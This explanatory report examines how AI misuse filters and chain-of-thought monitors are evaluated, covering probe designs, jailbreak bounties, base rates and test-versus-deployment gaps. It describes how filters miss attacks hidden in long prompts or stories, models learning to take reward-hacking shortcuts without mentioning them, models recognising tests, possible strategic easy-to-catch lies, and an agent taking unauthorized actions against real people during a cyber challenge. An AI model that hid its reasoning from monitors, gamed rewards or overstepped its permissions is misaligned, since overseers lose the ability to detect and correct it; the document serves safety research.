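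Someone still has to decide which outputs are dangerous. Kovacs, of SecurityWeek, reports that a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, and that Anthropic replied that some of the outputs came from other sources and the rest contained only general, public information. Anthropic may be right on both points, but it was judging whether its own guard had failed. A bounty is more convincing if an outside party applies the success criterion, or if the organizers publish it before the search for jailbreaks starts.

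The criterion also has to specify which system is being tested. One report in the first bounty seemed to answer all ten questions, until Sharma and colleagues traced its success to an error in how they had deployed the output classifier. They did not count it as a failure of the classifier, although a user of the deployed system would still have received the harmful text. Other routes bypass the classifiers completely. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes 11 months in which contractors used models without the biology classifiers. A bounty on the model with classifiers would not have tested that route.

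## Misuse filters tested on a weighted list of conditions

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested their misuse filters on nine fixed kinds of input and combined the error rates into one score, using weights they published. This is an explicit average-case evaluation, whereas in a jailbreak bounty, people search for one attack that works. Anyone who disagrees with the published weights can change them and check whether the same filter still scores best.

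### Why a filter trained on short prompts fails on long ones

The filters are probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe uses the activations for every token of a prompt, taken from a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini computes these anyway, so a probe needs less than a ten-thousandth of the compute it takes to process the prompt with a language model.

The probe must combine its token scores into one score for the prompt, and the simplest way is to average them. Suppose an attack takes up 100 tokens that score 10 each, and all other tokens score 0. In a prompt of 200 tokens the average is 5, but in a prompt of 900,000 tokens it is about 0.001. The long prompts in the tests were typically this size because the researchers had attached whole code repositories to the requests. The averaging probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones.

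An attention probe learns to give suspicious tokens more weight, but the weights must sum to 1. If each attack token gets 100 times the weight of an ordinary token, the attack has 99% of the total weight in the short prompt and 1% in the long one. The attention probe missed 88% of long attacks.

Taking the highest token score avoids this dilution but causes more false alarms on long prompts. Suppose each benign token has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others. A benign 1,000-token prompt then has a 0.1% chance of setting off the filter, and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance. One probe of this type caught every long attack but flagged 82% of the long benign prompts.

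The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes a weighted average within each run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest one. This prevents distant text from diluting an attack and reduces the influence of a single odd token. Although it was trained only on short prompts, the probe missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long benign prompts. An attention probe trained on long prompts also worked, but its training was 22 times as expensive.

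The idea of using windows came from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), which reports that probes trained on synthetic data generalized robustly to varied real-world data. The failures on long prompts are consistent with that result, but they show that "robust" applies only to the kinds of unfamiliar data tested.

### The nine conditions and their weights

The benign conditions include security questions that resemble attacks, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. For the known jailbreaks, the researchers applied existing tricks to their short attacks. For the last condition, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro disguise each attack as part of a story, then used a model to check that the reply was still harmful.

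They gave false alarms on ordinary requests a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on benign security questions 2. They wanted the filter almost never to flag ordinary users, but could accept occasional flags on security questions. Their formula as written applies these weights to each condition separately, but their published scores come out only if the weights apply to the average of each group:

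score = (50 × ordinary false alarms + 2 × security false alarms + 5 × misses)/57

The table shows each condition's resulting share of the score and the error rates of two probes. The window probe is the selected design. The peak probe has a similar network, but it has 20 learned weightings of the tokens instead of ten and uses the highest single-token score for each weighting.

| Condition | Error | Share of score | Window probe | Peak probe |
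|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary requests | False alarms | 43.9% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Long ordinary requests | False alarms | 43.9% | 1.2% | 6.5% |
| Short security questions | False alarms | 1.75% | 6.7% | 9.4% |
| Security conversations of several turns | False alarms | 1.75% | 11.5% | 24.6% |
| Short attacks | Misses | 1.75% | 8.6% | 8.4% |
| Long attacks | Misses | 1.75% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Attacks over several turns | Misses | 1.75% | 26.3% | 15.4% |
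| Known jailbreaks | Misses | 1.75% | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| Attacks disguised as stories | Misses | 1.75% | 42.5% | 22.7% |

The two sets of ordinary requests make up 88% of the score. One extra percentage point of false alarms on either set worsens the score as much as 25 extra percentage points of misses on any one kind of attack.

### Does the winner change?

The window probe wins under the published weights, but the peak probe wins under equal weights and on the worst condition.

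| Summary (lower is better) | Window probe | Peak probe |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 2.64% | 4.50% |
| Equal weights | 11.4% | 10.0% |
| Worst condition | 42.5% | 24.6% |

The window probe still wins if the published weights are somewhat off. If the seven smaller conditions keep equal weights, it wins as long as each set of ordinary requests counts at least 3.5 times as much as each smaller condition. In the published weights, each set counts 25 times as much. An operator whose users mostly send ordinary requests has good reason to prefer the window probe.

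This comparison is a little unfair to the peak probe. The researchers set every threshold to minimize weighted error on two validation sets, one of short ordinary requests and one of short attacks. A designer who cared most about the worst condition would have chosen different thresholds. Chance also played a part, since the researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best in validation. The peak probe's median version would have scored 7.6% and its best-scoring version 2.2%, which beats the window probe.

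A third probe combines the ten weightings of the window probe with the scoring method of the peak probe. It did better than both on all three summaries, at 2.50%, 9.4% and 23.0%, but Kramár and colleagues did not choose it because its results were much less certain.

The peak probe's error rate in its worst condition, 24.6%, also seems to rest on very little data. All the published error rates for multi-turn security conversations are multiples of 1/61, so this one is probably 15 errors in 61 conversations, with a 95% interval of about 16% to 37%. The window probe's 42.5% comes from 431 disguised attacks and is more precise, so the peak probe probably does have the lower error rate in its worst condition.

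Each condition is itself an average, so the miss rate for the worst condition can be lower than the miss rate for the worst attack. If the list of known jailbreaks had 40 entries and one of them always worked, that entry alone would produce a miss rate of 2.5%, which is about the miss rate of both probes.

Worst-case scores can have weights too. When Kramár and colleagues had an AI system search for new probe designs, they scored each design by its largest weighted error. The weights were 200 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 40 for false alarms on long prompts, 6.7 for false alarms on security questions, and 4 for misses. With these weights, a 0.5% false alarm rate on ordinary requests is as bad as a 25% miss rate. Across all nine conditions, the window probe's largest weighted error is 1.7 and the peak probe's is 2.6, so the window probe again does better. Using a worst case instead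 of an average still requires deciding how bad each error is.

The researchers also tried hard limits on false positive rates, which would have resembled the Hodges-Lehmann compromise, but found the sudden jumps in the score confusing. They first gave misses a weight of 1 in their score, then raised it to 5 after seeing how many attacks the probes missed. With the weight at 1, an attention probe that missed 92% of long attacks tied for third place among 15 filters. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they also tested as a filter by prompting it to classify requests, fell from first place to eighth.

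### How often a flag is right

The heavy weight on ordinary requests makes more sense once we consider how rare attacks are. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. Of a million requests, 100 are harmful and the filter flags 90 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 benign requests. The share of flags that are right is

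90/(90 + 1,000) ≈ 8%

Catching every attack would raise the share of flags that are right to only 9%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to 47%. At the window probe's false positive rate of 0.7% on short ordinary requests, only about 1.3% of flags would be right.

Whether 8% is acceptable depends on what the operator does with a flag. Suspending every flagged account would punish about 11 innocent users for each attacker. If each flag goes to a second filter that clears 95% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the correct flags, 81 correct flags and 50 false alarms remain, so 62% of the remaining flags are correct. Kramár and colleagues built a similar combination, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and sends the 8% that are uncertain to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It had a lower weighted error than the probe or Flash alone, though the uncertainty was wide.

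The base rate also shows what the published weights imply about harm. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a developer who considered all errors equally harmful would weight ordinary false alarms about 10,000 times as heavily as misses. Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms ten times as heavily, which amounts to treating a missed attack as about 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm. With the earlier weight of 1 for misses, a missed attack would count as about 200 times as harmful.

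### One prompt at a time

The unit of evaluation is whatever the evaluator labels and scores as a single case. Here it is one prompt, including any earlier turns in the conversation. The probes don't read Gemini's replies, and Kramár and colleagues leave that to future work.

Scoring a filter one message at a time does not measure how well it catches harm spread over many messages or accounts. If each message is harmless by itself, each belongs in the null class, and the test counts the filter as correct for letting it through. The filter could therefore score perfectly and still miss all such harm. To support a claim about this kind of harm, an evaluator has to label and score whole conversations, accounts or groups of accounts.

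An error rate measured on one unit, such as a message, doesn't apply to another, such as a user. If a filter has an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each benign message, a benign user who sends 1,000 messages has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. The multi-turn conditions partly address this problem because they include attacks whose harmful purpose becomes clear only over the whole conversation. The window probe missed 26% of these attacks and 9% of short ones. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a later model, covers account enforcement separately from the safeguards that operate while the model is responding.

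### Whether developers think their filters are good enough

The work by Kramár and colleagues informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini, but they wrote in January 2026 that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the filter. In October, Google gave vetted users access to a newer model without the usual safeguards, and the model went first to a select group of trusted cyber defenders (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). This removes some of the people most likely to cause false alarms from the filter's null class, but it does not show how many attacks the filter would miss.

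Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of misuse depends on which safeguards developers put in place and how they test them. He writes that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, because they were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

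The quoted passage makes the standard depend on the model's capability but gives no error rate. A filter can therefore become inadequate without missing more attacks than before, because each miss does more harm when the model is more capable. In the Gemini comparison, this would mean raising the weight on misses. If that weight rose from 5 to 50, the window probe would score 8.8% and the peak probe 6.9%. The peak probe scores better once the weight passes about 21, roughly four times the published figure.

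## When misbehavior changes in response to detection

Kramár and colleagues could rescore their filters under new weights because the nine sets of inputs stayed the same. But each round of training changes what a model does, including how it misbehaves. In October 2026, Google described a run in which training unintentionally moved a model toward shortcuts that a detector would be more likely to miss.

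### Shortcuts that the model stopped mentioning

A model trained with reinforcement learning sometimes finds a shortcut that earns a reward without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. Developers look for shortcuts by having a monitor, usually another language model, read the reasoning the model writes before answering. Guan, Wang and colleagues note in *Monitoring Monitorability* that this has worked well for catching misbehavior but may stop working as training methods change and models grow.

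Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small training run, not part of any production model, in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's safety report. During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

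Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in a batch of tasks at the start and 126 in a similar batch at the end, a 26% rise. It would have mentioned about 89 of the first 100 and taken 11 silently. Of the 126, it would have mentioned about 80 and taken 46 silently. A developer counting only the mentioned shortcuts would have seen a 10% improvement, and one counting the telltale words would have seen a 61% improvement.

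A detector that reads the reasoning might catch 95% of mentioned shortcuts and 5% of silent ones. Its true positive rate would then have been

0.888 × 0.95 + 0.112 × 0.05 = 85% at the start

0.636 × 0.95 + 0.364 × 0.05 = 62% at the end

Developers who validated the detector on early transcripts would have kept expecting a detection rate of 85%. The rate for each kind of shortcut never changed, so a worst-case figure of 5% would have been correct throughout. But to report it, they would have had to test silent shortcuts separately when only one shortcut in nine was silent.

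The model didn't need to know about a detector for this to happen. If a grader penalizes the shortcuts it reads about, shortcuts the model doesn't mention get more reward on average, and training makes them more common. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in mentions. This is only one comparison, and 36.4% is not an estimate for any model in public use.

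### The same mistake at OpenAI

Developers at OpenAI made a similar mistake and found no such effect. Micah Carroll and colleagues reported in May 2026 that some of the models that grade attempts in training had been able to read the chain of thought (CoT), the written reasoning. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined their evidence in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

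The affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts used to train GPT-5.4 Thinking. Seeing the reasoning made no measurable difference to the grader's scores. Guan and colleagues' monitorability score, which measures how much a monitor can learn from the reasoning, stayed fairly constant during the affected training. The researchers reran the training of another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found the score unaffected, but did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

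The two companies' results are compatible because Google directly penalized shortcuts in the reasoning in its run, while OpenAI's graders could see the reasoning but may have paid it little attention. Redwood Research's reviewer mostly agrees with OpenAI and thinks the evidence removes about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have caused.

The remaining concern is effects too small or too rare for these measurements to detect. Two graders with slightly different prompts might disagree 3% of the time, which could hide a 1% change caused by seeing the reasoning. The reviewer also imagines a model that mentions a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts and loses reward only in those attempts. That would be about 15 attempts in a million, yet training might still teach the model to stop mentioning the goal. The monitorability score would not change, because it summarizes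 common behavior. The reviewer puts the chance that something like this happened at roughly 3%.

OpenAI also ran experiments that put pressure on the reasoning, nearly all with more affected samples than any released model had. The properties OpenAI measured did not change substantially. The reviewer finds this convincing for those properties but suspects that others, such as whether a model ever mentions a misaligned goal, could change sooner. Anthropic has also made the mistake, exposing the reasoning in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for three of its models.

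### Routes out of the assumed class

Misbehavior can change into a form outside the class of alternatives that the evaluation assumed. This can happen because of training pressure, a newer or larger model, a change of context, a model recognizing that it is being tested, or an attacker searching for such a form. Each of these routes has different requirements, so a defense against one may not stop another.

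| Route | Knowledge of the detector | Feedback | Repeated attempts | What a defender can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pressure | Not needed | A reward that favors the change | Built into training | Keep detectors, and what they read, out of the reward |
| Newer or larger model | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Test the detector again on each model |
| Change of context | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Test on cases from actual use |
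| Recognition of a test | Enough to tell tests from use | Not needed | Not needed | Make tests resemble use and keep them out of training |
| Deliberate search | Helpful | Usually needed | Usually needed | Limit attempts and feedback |

In every case, the behavior must also remain harmful after it changes. If a model stops mentioning shortcuts because it has stopped taking them, the detector's lower count is correct. If an attacker disguises a request so heavily that the model gives a useless answer, the attacker has gained nothing by getting past the filter.

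### Training pressure

Developers can remove some of the pressure by hiding the reasoning from graders. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) shows that this is not always enough. Yan and Hewitt trained three open-weight models with rewards that depended only on the final output but contradicted the instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit and the model was rewarded for exceeding it. In another, the model scored two responses that people liked equally and was rewarded for favoring the one from Gemini. In the third, it was rewarded for code that passed some of its tests and failed others.

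The models produced the wrongly rewarded behavior 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for models trained on the correct reward. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of these cases. Some answers were three times as long as the word limit, although the reasoning before them was mainly about staying within it.

Google's comparison run, by contrast, showed no decline in mentions once the reasoning was hidden, possibly because the model already mentioned most of its shortcuts and would have had to learn to leave them out. The models in the other study learned a new behavior and may never have needed to reason about it in words. Their rewards were also artificial, since few real coding tasks reward a model for failing a test. The 18% result therefore shows that monitoring can fail without any pressure on the reasoning, but not how often this happens in commercial training.

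Yan and Hewitt also found a partial remedy. They gave a language model examples of attempts that earned different rewards, had it describe what the training seemed to reward, and put the description in the prompt during further training. The models then tended to mention the real reward in their reasoning. Monitorability rose by 24 or 42 percentage points on average, depending on the measure. The method does not require developers to know in advance what is wrong with the reward.

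Some developers may want to use a detector in training deliberately. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that this can produce either honest or evasive models, depending on the detector's accuracy and how tightly training is constrained. To find out which they have, developers need a second lie detection method that was not used in training. They also need to avoid using it to choose between finished models, because picking the model with the fewest flags is another form of selection.

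To guard against accidental pressure, OpenAI has built a system that searches its training runs for graders with access to the reasoning. This system addresses the mistake Google and OpenAI made, but it would not detect the flawed output rewards that Yan and Hewitt studied. To catch those, a developer has to check samples of finished work directly, including cases where the reasoning looks harmless.

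### Newer models and new contexts

A detector can lose accuracy when a developer replaces the model, even if the detector has no influence on training. Replacing the model can also improve accuracy. Cooney and colleagues found prompted lies easier to detect in more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71 depending on the detector, but they do not know whether the trend holds for lies learned in training.

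Newer models may also have abilities that nobody has thought to measure. One example is the ability to shape their written reasoning when told to. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at this, but the benchmark that showed it did not exist when Google released the model. A monitor validated on a model with little of this ability might do worse on one that could keep its intentions out of its reasoning.

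Korbak, Carroll and colleagues at OpenAI treat this ability as an early warning sign and plan to report it for each new frontier model, though they think it is unlikely to pose a major risk at present. They add that a low score does not guarantee that monitoring will work, because direct pressure on the reasoning could still make monitoring unreliable. Developers sometimes train new models on the outputs of older ones. Redwood Research's reviewer suspects that hard-to-monitor reasoning could spread this way, so a clean training run would not rule it out.

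A change of context can affect what a detector catches without any change to the model. One line of the system prompt cut the share of the Bird Labs organism's denials that a probe caught from 94% to 2%. Context can also turn harmless behavior into harmful behavior. Anthropic describes four incidents in cybersecurity evaluations where Claude's prompt described a simulation without internet access, although a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet. A misuse detector's null class should include attacks on simulated targets but not the same commands sent to a real company's server. A detector that relied on the prompt would have put both in the null class.

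A defender can deal with this by recording what a model could reach. Anthropic looked for similar incidents by scanning transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. That is reassuring, but even if the four were a random sample, finding all of them would show with 95% confidence only that the search catches at least 47% of such incidents.

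### Recognizing a test

A model can behave well during a test and badly afterward if some sign lets it distinguish tests from ordinary use. It doesn't need any information about how the detector works.

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026 raises the related question of whether a model that misbehaves in a test believes the harm is real. The institute had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organizations on the internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented people to help get it approved.

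These counts alone don't show whether Mythos 5 thought its targets were part of the exercise. An evaluator could test this by replaying the scenario and telling the model that the target is a real, unrelated person. If a model attacks only because it thinks nothing is real, it should attack less often when it believes the warning. If it believes the warning and attacks just as often, a mistake about what is real can't explain its behavior.

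Replays would be harder to interpret if a newer model attacked less but also said more often that it was being tested, because its lower attack rate could come from better values or from better recognition of the scenario.

The possible error depends on how often the model recognizes a test. Suppose it misbehaves at rate m when it does not suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in a share r of cases, an evaluation will measure

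measured rate = (1 − r) × m

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic found that Mythos considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioral tests. With r at 0.29, the rate in unsuspecting use would be only 1.4 times the measured one. But suspicion was especially common in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with a lot of autonomy. If r were 0.95 in those scenarios, that rate would be 20 times the measured one. The true r could also be higher than the observed one, since a model may suspect a test without showing any sign that researchers can detect.

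Evaluators can make it harder for a model to recognize tests by building them from records of ordinary use. They should also keep the tests, and material that resembles them, out of training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that such training could make a model better at spotting tests. However, a realistic test with live internet access can reach people who never agreed to take part. Monitoring the deployed model avoids the need to imitate real use, but it finds misbehavior only once it can do harm.

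### An attacker who keeps trying

An attacker can choose an attack after the defender has settled on a detector, but needs information about the detector to benefit from going second. An attacker without a copy of the detector has to learn from its responses, as participants did in the jailbreak bounties. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the operator suspends the account after three failures, the chance falls to 3%. Suspension works only if new accounts are hard to get, because 40 accounts with three attempts each raise the chance to 70%.

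An operator can also withhold feedback by quietly flagging a reply for later review. If the operator blocks the reply instead, the attacker learns at once that the attempt failed. But a flagged reply still reaches the attacker, so flagging suits cases where one answer does little harm but a pattern over weeks would be serious. When the first answer could be disastrous, the operator has to block it and accept that the attacker will learn something.

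Keeping the detector's design secret adds some protection, but the operator may not know when the secret has leaked, so it is safer to plan around a detection rate measured with attackers who know the design. If the operator later fixes the weaknesses those attackers found, the detector should be tested again, because the old results are for the earlier version.

### Carrying a test result over to deployment

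In an appendix, Cooney and colleagues work out what it would take for a test result to support a claim about a deployed model. Their example is the claim that there is less than a 5% chance that a certain model believes it has a goal of copying itself out of its developer's control. The evidence would come from a contest where a red team builds lying models and a blue team tries to detect the lies at an acceptable false positive rate. The contest would have to solve the circular problem of proving that the models are lying, and it would also have to meet two other conditions.

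The pressure on the detector in the contest must be at least as strong as that in real training and deployment. Otherwise the red team's lies may be easier to catch than the deployed model's, which would make the measured detection rate too high. Red teams have much less computing power and data than frontier model developers. They might compensate by training their models directly against the detectors or by exploring a wider range of lying models, but nobody knows how much scale these methods can replace. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help researchers compare a red team's pressure with a developer's.

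The other condition is that the models must not behave strategically during the test. A capable model might recognize that researchers are evaluating a lie detector and inflate the detector's score by telling lies that are easy to catch, saving subtler ones for deployment. Cooney and colleagues think this may be easier to prevent than other kinds of deliberate underperformance, because a red team can check whether a lie got past the detector and train the model to evade detection as well as it can. They are less sure that such training would preserve the evidence that the model believes what it denies.

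Doubt about either condition can matter as much as the detector's score. The auditor who began with a 20% chance that a model had a hidden goal needed a detector that catches about 79% of lies before an unflagged denial could bring that chance below 5%. If the auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that the test result does not carry over, in which case the detector would miss the lie, the detector must catch 0.79/0.9, or about 88%, of lies in testing. If the chance of such a failure is above about 21%, even a perfect test score is not enough.

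Cooney and colleagues did not test their own detectors under this kind of pressure, but they call it an important next step. They expect researchers to need several rounds of these contests, with better detectors each time, and they are not sure the argument can ever be fully satisfactory.
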